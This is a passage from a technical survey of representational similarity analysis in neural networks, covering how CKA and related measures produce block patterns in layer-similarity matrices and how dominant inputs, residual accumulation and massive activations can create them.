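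A CKA matrix of LLaDA might look quite different from a cosine similarity matrix. Suppose each token's vector has an entry c that is the same for all tokens and both layers, while the rest of the vector has length r and is unrelated between the layers. The cosine similarity is then c²/(c² + r²), or 0.9 when c is three times r. CKA subtracts each dimension's mean, which removes the constant entry, so debiased CKA would be about 0. If the large entry varies between tokens, it could dominate CKA as well.

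To isolate the effect of the training objective, Conzelmann and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models that differed only in whether they learned by diffusion or by left-to-right prediction. The average similarity among the first four layers was 0.877 in the diffusion model and 0.818 in the left-to-right model. Among the last four, the diffusion model had the lower average, at 0.787 compared with 0.829. These averages include each layer's comparison with itself. Without the self-comparisons, the averages are 0.84 and 0.76 for the first four layers, and 0.72 and 0.77 for the last four. Neither small model had an oversized dimension, so the diffusion objective seems to make early layers more alike even without one.

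*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) also finds redundant early layers in models trained by diffusion from the start. A model's starting weights also affect its similarity matrix. Conzelmann and colleagues found that DREAM-7B, a diffusion model made by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B, has almost the same matrix as Qwen.

Diffusion training doesn't always produce this pattern. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* reports a 12-layer diffusion model in which CKA drops sharply after layer 5. The late layers, rather than the early ones, are nearly identical to each other, and their average CKA with the early layers is only 0.060. Model size alone is unlikely to explain the reversal, because Conzelmann and colleagues' 160-million-parameter diffusion model also had more similar early layers. The choice of measure may explain it, since Conzelmann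 and colleagues used cosine similarity instead of CKA.

### How reasoning training changes the matrix

Lee and colleagues used a method borrowed from brain mapping to compare base and reasoning-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families. The curve of coordinates they derived from the CKA matrix kept broadly the same shape after reasoning training. The differences were largest in a single run of consecutive layers, covering 15–35% of the layers, where the average change was 1.29 to 2.69 times that elsewhere.

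The edges of this run depend on a threshold and on the inputs. In the Llama model, the usual threshold selected 15 of 32 layers, so Lee and colleagues raised it for that model, which left layers 15 to 22. With Wikipedia text, the same model's run was layers 7 to 12, and with random words it was layers 1 to 5.

The researchers then copied the run's weights from each reasoning-trained model into the matching instruction-tuned model. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 points on the MATH collection, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on the two AIME competitions. In all 18 combinations of model and test, these transplants did better than the average transplant of the same width elsewhere, although many of the differences were within the margin of error. They also did better than transplants centred on the layers whose CKA scores had changed most, so the coordinates were a better guide to which layers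 to copy than the raw changes in the matrix.

The selected run of layers need not be a block. Lee and colleagues followed layers 8 to 14 of OLMo 3 7B, a model with published training checkpoints, and found that the similarity within the run rose early in training and then fell below its initial level. Transplants from this run still improved the base model's mathematics, even though a search for bright squares in the similarity matrix would not have singled out the run.

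### Nearest neighbours across 24 models

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein provide evidence that a model does not carry one representation unchanged through its middle layers, even when those layers form a large block. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 language models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters and recorded the last token's activations at every layer. At each layer, they found the 10 other texts with the most similar activations to each text. The score for two layers is the average share of these neighbours that the layers have in common, which would be about 0.005 by chance.

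For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. Many of the neighbours at layer 10 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so that feature may have dominated the arrangement there. The neighbours at layer 30 had no obvious common feature.

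When Wolfram and Schein compared every layer of one model with every layer of another, the highest scores generally lay along a diagonal, at matching fractions of the two models' depths. If the middle layers held one unchanging representation, a middle layer of Llama would match all of Gemma's middle layers about equally well, and the matrix would contain a flat square. The diagonal means that the inputs' nearest neighbours keep changing from layer to layer. Random drift can't explain this change, because separately trained models go through similar neighbours in the same order.

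This is compatible with a block in a CKA matrix. Suppose the 2,048 texts form four equal groups that lie far apart, and the next layer rearranges the texts at random within each group. CKA stays close to 1 because the distances between groups dominate it, but only about 2% of a text's ten nearest neighbours would be the same in both layers. The block would correctly show that the broad arrangement persists, but the model could still be changing the arrangement within each group substantially.

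Later layers were relatively similar to one another, which blurred the diagonal, and many middle layers of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B corresponded to just a few in Mistral-7B. The diagonal disappeared when the inputs were random strings of characters. Early and late layers were still similar across models, because both grouped the strings by their last few characters, but the middle layers were not.

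### What recurs and what varies

| Study | Model and activations | Measure | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues | fine-tuned encoders, classifier token | linear CKA | two blocks in RoBERTa and ALBERT, rarely any in ELECTRA |
| Raghu and colleagues | supervised vision transformers, several sites per layer | debiased linear CKA | nearly uniform, with a grid |
| Xie and colleagues | 12-layer vision transformers | CKA | 0.9–1.0 with masked-image training, 0.5–1.0 with labels |
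| *CAST* | four language models, before the residual addition | RBF CKA | three phases, read by eye |
| *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* | 12-layer diffusion language model, residual stream | linear CKA | two blocks, divided after layer 5 |
| Conzelmann and colleagues | LLaDA-8B, every token | cosine similarity | near-identical early layers |
| Wolfram and Schein | 24 language models, last token | shared nearest neighbours | a diagonal between models |

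The most consistent finding in left-to-right language models is that the first few layers differ from those that follow. The last layer, or last few layers, often differ too. The number of blocks in between varies, and "three phases" often refers to little more than the early, middle and late layers.

Four studies of Llama-3.1-8B show how much the choice of measure matters. Goel and colleagues found nearly uniform CKA apart from the first and last layers, though with only 32 rows per matrix. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* finds a stable region from about layer 4 to near the end. Conzelmann and colleagues found distinct early layers and increasingly similar later ones, and Wolfram and Schein found that the nearest neighbours keep changing. These results are compatible if the broad arrangement settles early while the details continue to change. None supports a sharp boundary in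 the middle of the model.

### Boundaries and the names given to blocks

A block boundary is a measured drop in similarity between two particular layers on particular inputs. The similarity matrix contains no information about what the layers on either side do, so a name such as "feature extraction" is a claim that needs other evidence.

In *CAST*, the name "compression" comes from an analysis separate from CKA, which approximates each layer by a linear map and counts the directions that the map transmits strongly. In GPT-2 this count drops sharply from 728 at layer 2 to 323 at layer 3. It then climbs steadily to 756 at layer 11, so no comparable step marks the end of compression. In RoBERTa the count stays high throughout. It also stays high when the paper repeats the analysis with features that approximate an RBF kernel, the type of kernel used for its CKA matrix. The more specific roles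 that *CAST* lists for GPT-2, such as "syntax analysis" for layers 3 and 4, come from earlier research, much of it on BERT.

A block boundary can separate layers that apply the same function. Phang and colleagues found two blocks in ALBERT even though all its layers share the same weights, so the boundary there marks a change in the representation rather than in the operation.

Some names for blocks have better support. Phang and colleagues describe the late layers of their fine-tuned models as task-specific after comparing them with the untuned model and attempting the task without fine-tuned layers. Lee and colleagues call their selected layers a "reasoning-related region" only after transplanting them improved performance in mathematics. Even then, the name doesn't mean that the ability resides only in those layers. Using the same method, they selected layers 13 to 18 in a medical version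 of Llama. Copying these layers into the general model raised its accuracy on medical exam questions by 6.4 points, but replacing them in the medical model with the general model's layers did not measurably reduce its accuracy.

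## Checking whether one direction or a few inputs make the block

A block in a CKA matrix may depend on a single direction of variation, which may itself depend on a handful of inputs. Linear CKA weights each pair of principal components by the product of their variances, so one component with very large variance can determine the scores across many consecutive layers. Two studies of image networks give the most complete account of how this happens, tracing a block in the heatmap back to the images that caused it.

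### The block in large ResNets

Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the depth from 32 to 164 layers and, separately, multiplied the number of channels by up to ten, training each design ten times. The block appeared in the larger networks, and in smaller ones when they had less training data. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, networks had to be deeper than on CIFAR-10 before the block appeared, which again suggests that it depends on the network's capacity relative to its task.

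Inside the block, the first principal component explained most of each layer's variance. Nguyen and colleagues drew a second heatmap of the squared cosine between each pair of layers' first components, and it looked much like the CKA matrix. When they subtracted the first component from every layer and recomputed CKA, the block almost disappeared.

Subtracting a layer's largest component could change any CKA matrix, so networks without a block are needed as a comparison. In those networks, the first component explained little of the variance, its heatmap did not resemble the CKA matrix, and subtracting it changed almost nothing. Among runs of a single design, those with a visible block also had more of their variance in the first component.

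The block also coincided with layers that contributed little to accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations. Classifier accuracy rose steadily with depth in networks without a block but hardly improved across the layers within a block. They then deleted residual units (the small groups of convolutions that each residual connection bridges) one at a time from the end of each of the network's three stages. Deletions from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy in networks with a block, unlike in networks without one.

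About the same proportion of units was active in layers inside the block as in layers outside it, so the layers inside were still applying nonlinear transformations. The block also appeared in wide networks without residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so carrying earlier content forward in this way can't be the only cause.

Layers outside the block resembled layers in other training runs, but layers inside it differed greatly between runs. One would expect the dominant direction to appear in every run if it captured something important about the photographs, so this difference suggests it was noise, though it is odd that so many layers would preserve noise.

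### The inputs behind the component

Nguyen and Raghu looked at where each test image lay along the first component. In networks with a block, most images lay close together, while a few lay orders of magnitude further out than the median. These dominant inputs were the same in different layers of the block, which is why the layers' first components matched. In networks without a block, the images formed a single cluster, and the ones furthest out differed between layers.

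The dominant images within each network looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in another trained from a different random start. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, the shared features included pink backgrounds and large dark spots. The block could therefore reflect a real property of the data, though not necessarily the same property in every run.

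To test whether these images caused the block, Nguyen and Raghu removed them from the test set and recomputed the matrix. Removing the most dominant 10% erased the block in all three ResNet-164 runs they examined, and in one of them removing 1% was enough. Only the set of images had changed, while the network's weights stayed the same, so the layers that looked near-identical in the heatmap were alike mainly in how they separated a few images from all the others.

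Dominant images also produced much longer activation vectors than typical images did. To check that the background colour was responsible, Nguyen and Raghu filled a whole image with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. This plain image activated the block's layers even more strongly than the original photograph did. Solid blue had this effect only in the network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds, and solid white only in the network whose dominant images had white backgrounds. Solid green had little effect in either network.

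The number of dominant inputs varies between models. In a random batch of 128 images, a wide ResNet-38 had 14 dominant inputs and a ResNet-164 had two. Removing a fixed 1% of inputs would therefore be enough for some models but would leave most of the dominant inputs in others.

The block also depended on where the test images came from. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 kept their blocks when Nguyen and Raghu computed the matrix on corrupted versions of the same photographs, or on CIFAR-100, whose photographs were collected the same way. The matrices looked very different on the tissue images. These results suggest recomputing a language model's matrix on texts that differ in format and source as well as topic.

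### Training without the block

If the block came from one oversized component, limiting that component during training should prevent it. Nguyen and Raghu added a penalty to the training loss for any layer whose first component explained more than 20% of the variance:

$$\alpha \max\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i} - 0.2,\; 0\right)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along component i and α sets the strength of the penalty. They chose 20% after examining networks without a block. The penalty eliminated the block, and accuracy did not suffer:

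| Training data | Network | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-224 | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 77.8% | 79.2% |

So the block was not necessary for these networks to perform well. The small gains are harder to interpret, and Nguyen and Raghu caution that a penalty aimed at the block may affect training in other ways. The experiment also does not show whether the redundant layers became useful once the block was gone, or stayed redundant without this appearing in the heatmap.

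Randomly altering the colours of the training images also reduced the block, as one would expect if background colour caused it. Starting from a pretrained network or using very small batches weakened it too, though the largest networks still showed some of it.

In one ResNet-110, the block formed early in training. The first component began to explain most of the variance after about 30 steps, and the heatmap changed little after epoch 20 of 300, but the dominant images kept changing long after that. What the layers share can therefore change between two checkpoints even if their heatmaps look the same. Comparing the checkpoints directly with CKA would reveal the change.

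Nguyen and Raghu studied large networks trained on small image datasets and left language models for further work. Two findings suggest that language models may behave similarly. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* found that the first component of LLaMA-2 chat models stays almost the same from layer to layer. Language models also have massive activations on a few tokens, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once these form, the tokens' activations stay highly consistent across layers.

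### Why one input can decide the score

Davari and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how a few inputs can have so much influence. Take the centred activation matrix X of a layer with n inputs, and make a copy X′. In the copy, leave a subset S of the inputs in place and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

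$$\lim_{c \to \infty} \mathrm{CKA}(X, X') = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|x_i\|^2} \cdot \sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here ρ is the fraction of inputs in S, $\bar{x}_S$ is their average activation before the move, and the denominator below it is the average squared length of all the inputs. The last factor contains γ, the layer's effective number of dimensions.

The theorem also covers a single extreme input. Because CKA centres the activations, moving 9,999 inputs to the right is the same as moving the remaining one to the left. If S contains only that input, ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1/9,999. The middle factor is 1 if the input originally had a typical length, and the last factor is 10 with 100 effective dimensions. The product is about 0.001, the limit given earlier.

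The reason becomes clear from the Gram matrices. When c is very large, the displacement dwarfs all other variation in the copy, and its Gram matrix approaches a multiple of $pp^\top$, where p is a list of length 1 that separates S from the rest. CKA then becomes

$$\frac{p^\top K p}{\|K\|_F}$$

where K is the Gram matrix of the original layer. For a single extreme input, p is almost 1 at that input and almost 0 everywhere else, so the numerator is roughly the squared length of one input. The denominator reflects all n of them: it equals n times the average squared length, divided by $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The more inputs there are, the lower the limit.

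If two layers instead share the same extreme input, both Gram matrices approach a multiple of the same $pp^\top$, and CKA approaches 1 however differently the layers represent the other inputs. The table gives both cases for 10,000 inputs and 100 effective dimensions, using the ordinary formula. In both, the extreme input moves in a direction in which the others do not vary.

| Distance moved, in typical lengths | Two identical layers, input moved in one | Two unrelated layers, input moved in both |
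|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Suppose one input's representation becomes extreme at layer 5 and stays extreme until layer 30. CKA would then be close to 1 between any two layers in that range and close to 0 between those layers and the ones on either side, so the heatmap would show a bright square with sharp edges. The edges would mark real changes at those depths, but only in one input.

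Debiased CKA protects against a single extreme input of this kind. It discards the inner product of each input with itself, which is the only entry that grows in this example, so the debiased scores would stay at 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second. It doesn't protect against two or more inputs that are extreme in the same direction, because their inner products with each other are also very large. Nguyen and Raghu used the debiased estimator and still found blocks, because their dominant images came in groups. In a language model, the first token of every text may be extreme, so there would be at least as many extreme rows as texts.

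A group of inputs can also produce the same effect with less extreme values. If 100 of the 10,000 inputs move together, they produce the scores in the table at about a tenth of the distance, so moving them three typical lengths has the same effect as moving a single input 30 typical lengths.

### Rewriting the heatmap

Davari and colleagues then tested how far they could change a whole CKA matrix without changing what the network does. They further trained a trained network on two objectives: reproducing its original outputs and matching a CKA matrix they had chosen. The balance between the two shifted automatically whenever accuracy fell too far.

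A small convolutional network's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when it was trained to make all its layers as similar as possible, and to 85.4% when it was trained to make them as dissimilar as possible. On corrupted photographs, which it had not seen in training, its average accuracy stayed within half a point of the original. Networks were also trained to produce heatmaps shaped like a Christmas tree and a carrot, again with little loss of accuracy.

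They used the same method on the blocks that Nguyen and colleagues had described. Wide ResNet-34s have a CKA matrix quite unlike that of a standard-width ResNet-34. After further training, three wide networks had nearly the same matrix as the standard one, and their accuracies changed from 93.9% to 93.3%, from 93.7% to 94.1%, and from 93.7% to 93.2%.

The results were less even for an eight-layer vision transformer. Its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 88.5% when all layers were made similar, and to 85.2% when all layers were made dissimilar. One possible reason is that the residual stream makes neighbouring layers similar by default, so pushing them apart disrupts the model's computation more.

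Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the convolutional network whose layers had all been made similar. Part of a single class of images had moved far away from everything else. The training objective did not specify this shift, but the network still learned the kind of change the theorem describes.

These experiments establish that neither a network's CKA matrix nor its accuracy determines the other. They are weaker evidence about matrices from ordinary training, where nobody optimises the heatmap. Davari and colleagues make the same point and say they do not mean to discredit earlier work that used CKA. The further training also changed the weights, so the modified networks may have computed their answers differently from the originals.

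### Small components that matter

Extreme inputs can make CKA very sensitive to changes that have no effect on the model, but it can also miss changes that matter. In the BERT experiment described earlier, Ding and colleagues had to delete 97% of a layer's components before CKA showed a notable difference, and by then a classifier had lost much of its accuracy. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on a ResNet-18 and found that 99% had to be deleted. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), keeping only the 300 largest components still gave a CKA with the full representation of 0.972 for a vision model and 0.993 for a language model.

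Ding and colleagues turned the deletion test into a benchmark. They used ten BERT models trained from different random starts and made 14 versions of each layer by deleting different numbers of components. They measured each version's distance from the version on which a sentiment classifier did best, and compared that distance with the classifier's loss of accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.87 for PWCCA, the weighted form of canonical correlation.

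A second benchmark used different layers of the ten models instead of deleted components, which is closer to what a similarity matrix compares. CKA did slightly better than Procrustes distance on this benchmark, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 on two classification tasks, against 0.86 and 0.89. CKA can therefore still be a reasonable guide to depth despite its insensitivity to small components. That insensitivity matters most when two layers share their large components but differ in the small ones, as layers inside a block may well do.

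CKA scores can also stay high when the whole model fails. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) removed half the layers of language models, which reduced their accuracy on multiple-choice science questions to chance. The remaining layers still had high CKA scores with the deep layers of the original model.

### Procrustes distance as a cross-check

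Orthogonal Procrustes distance, the difference that remains after the best rotation, gives small components more influence than CKA does. With both activation matrices centred and scaled to length 1, the squared distance is

$$d^2 = \min_{Q} \|X - YQ\|_F^2 = 2 - 2\,\|Y^\top X\|_*$$

where Q is any orthogonal matrix and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of the same singular values, and squaring gives the largest ones most of the influence.

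Suppose one shared component explains 70% of the variance in two layers, and the remaining variance is spread evenly over 100 dimensions that the layers do not share. Their CKA is 0.998, while the sum of singular values is 0.7, which reflects the 30% of the variance that is unrelated. *Contravariance Theory* proves that a CKA close enough to 1 guarantees a small Procrustes distance, but 0.998 is evidently not close enough here. When Cloos and colleagues optimised both scores against recordings from a monkey's brain, they also found that a high CKA did not imply a high Procrustes score, although the reverse held.

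Procrustes distance can't replace removing the shared component. If that component explains 99% of the variance, the sum of singular values is at least 0.99 whatever the other components do. Procrustes distance also overstates similarity when there are too few rows, and by more than CKA does. For unrelated Gaussian layers with 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 rows, the sum of singular values is about 0.17, compared with 0.04 for ordinary CKA. Shuffling the rows of one layer shows the baseline for unrelated layers in a given dataset.

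### Other kernels and nearest neighbours

Changing the kernel also changes how much the extreme inputs count. Nguyen and Raghu recomputed their matrices with a cosine kernel, which divides every activation vector by its length, and with RBF kernels of several widths. The blocks were strongest with the linear kernel. Removing the dominant images eliminated the blocks with every kernel.

The cosine kernel does not solve the problem because the activations of dominant images point in similar directions, even though their lengths differ. The kernel still groups these images apart from the others, and any two layers that preserve the grouping look similar. With the RBF kernel, a dominant image is far from every other image, including other dominant ones, so its similarity to each is close to 0. A block that is bright with the linear kernel and faint with the RBF kernel is probably due to extreme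 inputs, but they may also be the cause of a block that stays bright with both.

The RBF kernel is also less robust to groups of inputs than to single inputs. Davari and colleagues generated two clusters of 10,000 points each and moved one away from the other without changing the arrangement of points within either. CKA between the original and altered data quickly fell below 0.2 with the linear kernel and with RBF kernels whose widths were 0.5 and 1 times the median distance. Only CKA with a width of 0.2 times the median was unaffected, and at that width it captures little beyond close neighbours.

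Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, use a measure that keeps only the k nearest neighbours of each input and gives the nearest ones the most weight. Every input has the same total weight, so one with a very large activation can't dominate the score. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, CKA with an RBF kernel as wide as the median distance produced the familiar block. With the new measure, the block was fainter throughout and disappeared in the later layers.

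The disappearance does not prove that the original block was spurious. A nearest-neighbour measure ignores the broad arrangement of the inputs, so it can't detect a block in which the layers share that arrangement and differ in local detail. Islam and colleagues also compared the measures on the six tests of the ReSi benchmark, including one that tests whether a measure can distinguish models trained with different amounts of label noise. Their method ranked best on vision models, but CKA ranked best on the language models BERT and ALBERT.

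Measures that use only the order of distances offer another check. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) compares a representation with a copy in which 2% of the points have moved, and derives limits on how much such points can change an ordinal score. The limits depend on the proportion of points that moved, not how far they moved. An ordinal measure is therefore well suited to detecting the problem in the theorem, but it also can't show whether the unmoved 98% matter to the model.

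### A procedure for a transformer

The ResNet studies suggest a sequence of checks for any block. These checks need only the recorded activations, so they take less compute than experiments on the model.

1. For each layer, plot the first component's share of the variance, $\lambda_1/\sum_i\lambda_i$, below the similarity matrix. Plot $\lambda_1^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ as well, because CKA depends on squared variances. A component with 30% of the variance has 95% of this squared total if the rest is spread evenly over 100 dimensions.
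2. Draw a heatmap of the squared cosine between the layers' first components, using their lists of positions over the inputs. If it shows the same block as the CKA matrix, the first component is the likely cause.
3. Subtract the first component from every layer and recompute CKA. If v is the component's direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation matrix is $X - Xvv^\top$. Repeat with the first two and first three components removed, because *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* found that the changes in CKA between layers followed the top three components, while the first alone was nearly constant.
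4. Go back to the original activations and choose a layer in the middle of the block. Square each input's position on the first component, with the list of positions scaled to length 1. The squares add up to 1, so each is that input's share of the component's variance. Look at the inputs with the largest shares and note what they have in common.
5. Remove the top 1% of these inputs from every layer, centre the activations again and recompute the matrix. Then do the same with the top 10%. For comparison, remove equal numbers of inputs at random.
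6. Recompute the original matrix with Procrustes distance and with an RBF kernel, and run the boundary tests again on every matrix that still seems to have a block.

All the heatmaps need the same colour scale, or a faint remaining block may look as strong as the original. The two removals together narrow down the cause:

| Without the first component | Without the dominant inputs | Likely source of the block |
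|---|---|---|
| block disappears | block disappears | a few extreme inputs |
| block disappears | block remains | one direction along which many inputs differ |
| block remains | block disappears | extreme inputs in several directions |
| block remains | block remains | several directions and many inputs |

A block in the second row can still be informative. If half the texts are in English and half in French, the first component may separate the two languages. No small group of texts would be responsible for the block, so removing 10% of the texts would change it little. The block would show that a run of layers keeps the languages apart to the same degree, which is a much narrower finding than "these layers represent the texts in the same way".

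## Checking what the residual stream itself contributes

A block can pass every check on dominant components and inputs and still be weak evidence of what the layers compute, because each state of the residual stream contains the previous one. State i is the stream after layer i, and state 0 is the initial token vectors. In many language models, a few tokens also have extreme values in the stream through most of the network. Both effects make layers look alike, but they need different controls.

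### Similarity from accumulation alone

Consider a hypothetical model in which every layer writes the same amount and no two layers write related content. Let $U_k$ be the centred activation matrix of layer k's update, and $U_0$ that of the starting state. State i is then $U_0 + U_1 + \dots + U_i$, and its Gram matrix is

$$K_i = \sum_{k=0}^{i} U_k U_k^\top + \sum_{k \neq l} U_k U_l^\top$$

The second sum contains the cross terms. They vanish if any two updates write to directions at right angles to each other, so we neglect them. Suppose also that the matrices $U_k U_k^\top$ all have the same norm g and are mutually orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two of them entry by entry and adding up gives 0. For i < j, only the terms that both states contain contribute to $\mathrm{tr}(K_i K_j)$, which is therefore $(1+i)g^2$. The norms of the two Gram matrices are $g\sqrt{1+i}$ and $g\sqrt{1+j}$,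 so

$$\mathrm{CKA}(i, j) = \sqrt{\frac{1+i}{1+j}}$$

The CKA score is 0.71 between states 0 and 1 and 0.98 between states 20 and 21. Layer 21 adds as much new content as layer 1, but to a stream that already holds 21 equal contributions. Across ten layers, the score is 0.30 between states 0 and 10 and 0.82 between states 20 and 30. The heatmap has a bright area that widens towards the output, which is easy to mistake for a late block.

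With this pattern, the largest drop in similarity between adjacent states is always the first, so a rule that places a boundary at the largest drop will place it right after the input. Comparing the matrix with a smooth one that has the same average decay doesn't fix this, because the comparison assumes that similarity fades equally fast at every depth.

If the updates differ in size, the score is $\sqrt{S_i/S_j}$, where $S_i$ is the sum of the squared norms of the first i + 1 Gram matrices. A single large update can then produce a block. For example, if layer 10's update is 3.2 times as large as the others, its Gram matrix has ten times the norm. States 9 and 10 then score 0.30 instead of 0.95, and states 10 and 20 score 0.96 instead of 0.72. The CKA matrix has a sharp boundary before state 10 and a bright square after it, even though the layers inside the square write unrelated content.

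### How real models compare with a running sum

A deep model can't give every layer its own directions, because the stream has only d dimensions. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, work out the case in which updates share directions but remain uncorrelated over the inputs, so that $U_k^\top U_l = 0$. Writing $C_i$ for the sum of $U_k^\top U_k$ over everything in state i, the second form of the CKA formula gives

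$$\mathrm{CKA}(i, j) = \frac{\|C_i\|_F^2}{\|C_i\|_F \, \|C_j\|_F} = \frac{\|C_i\|_F}{\|C_j\|_F}$$

If all the updates have the same covariance, the CKA between states i and j is (1 + i)/(1 + j), or 0.50 for states 0 and 1 and 0.95 for states 20 and 21. If no two updates share a direction, it is the square root of that ratio. Smaller updates make the CKA higher. In a simulation with 32 layers, where each update was a tenth the size of the starting state and unrelated to the others, Gahtan and colleagues found an average CKA of 0.992 between adjacent states.

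They then measured sixteen language models on 10,000 web passages, with one averaged vector per passage. Their summary measure, effective depth, is 1 divided by the average of all entries in the CKA matrix, including the diagonal. The average CKA values below are the reciprocals of effective depth. The "uncorrelated updates" column shows what the average would be if the updates were unrelated but the starting state and each update kept their measured sizes.

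| Model | Measured average CKA | Uncorrelated updates | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

In all sixteen models, the states are more alike than they would be if updates of the same sizes were uncorrelated. Accumulation therefore explains only part of the similarity. The rest comes largely from similarity between the updates. When Gahtan and colleagues included the measured similarity between updates in their calculation, the predicted states were even more alike than the real ones.

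The formula can also serve as a baseline for a particular block. One records the updates, computes $\|C_i\|_F/\|C_j\|_F$ for every pair of states, and checks whether the same square appears. If it does, the sizes and directions of the updates are enough to explain the block. If it doesn't, updates in that range are related across inputs, which is more interesting, although a few extreme tokens could still be responsible.

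The overall brightness of a matrix is a poor guide to learning. Llama-3.1-8B's layers were more alike before training than after it, while those of the two Qwen models were less alike. Gahtan and colleagues tried several random initialisations for seven of the models and found that the choice made almost no difference. An untrained network is a useful control for boundaries, since a boundary already present before training must come from the architecture or the initialisation. However, training changes the sizes of the updates, so a boundary that appears only in the trained model could still be the result of one large update.

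Gahtan and colleagues tested the role of the residual connection by weakening it in a small 12-layer language model. Mild weakening left the effective depth unchanged. Weakening it enough to make the states clearly more distinct also made training fail. Researchers therefore can't train a normal model without the connection to see which blocks remain, although Raghu and colleagues removed it from a single layer of a vision transformer.

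### Massive activations

Real models have something similar to the large update in the hypothetical model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a handful of values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one state of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was about 2,600 and the median 0.2. They call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median of its state.

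Massive activations occur in a few fixed dimensions and on a few tokens. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break also has them. In Mistral-7B, so do other punctuation marks and words with little meaning, such as "of". The values of these activations hardly depend on the text.

The extreme values also appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, they emerge at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the process in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers, usually through their MLPs, write the extreme values when a token's vector points in a particular direction. The layers in between typically write values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same dimensions, so the residual stream carries the extreme values forward almost unchanged. Near the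 end, one or more layers cancel the extreme values by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, the extreme values appear at layer 7, and layers 35 and 36 remove them.

In Qwen3-4B, which has no special start token, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also locates the jump at layer 7. The normalisation before that layer's MLP amplifies the first token more than the others, and the MLP then amplifies it much further. After that layer, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for every text.

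Training produces these values, so an untrained network can't control for them. In Gahtan and colleagues' untrained Gemma-3-4B, the first token's vector had the same norm (length) as those of other tokens.

### One token can make a block

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one very long token vector forces a single direction to dominate a layer. Let X hold the uncentred activations of one text, with one row per token. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ satisfies

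$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R$$

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. The proof takes the first token's direction and adds up the squared lengths of all the tokens along it. The first token contributes M and the others contribute αR. Since $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest such total for any direction, it can't be smaller. The leading direction therefore accounts for at least (M + αR)/(M + R) of the total squared length, which is close to 1 when M is much larger than R.

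In one study of six language models, the first token's norm rose by a factor of 10³ to 10⁴ on school mathematics problems. At the same layers, the entropy of the squared singular values fell below 0.5 bits. This entropy is low when a few directions account for almost all of the representations' total squared norm.

They then tested whether the long vector caused the drop. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed the first layer's MLP output for the first token only. That token's norm then stayed within twice that of other tokens, whereas in the unmodified model it is 100 or 1,000 times as large (the paper gives both figures). The entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In models where the massive activations build up over several layers, removing one contribution reduced the effect and removing all of them eliminated it.

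Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured entropy within single layers and did not compute CKA, so the link to blocks is an inference from the algebra. Low entropy in two layers shows that each has a dominant direction, but CKA between them is high only if the inputs also lie in similar positions along those two directions. They do if the same token is extreme in both layers, which persistent massive activations make likely.

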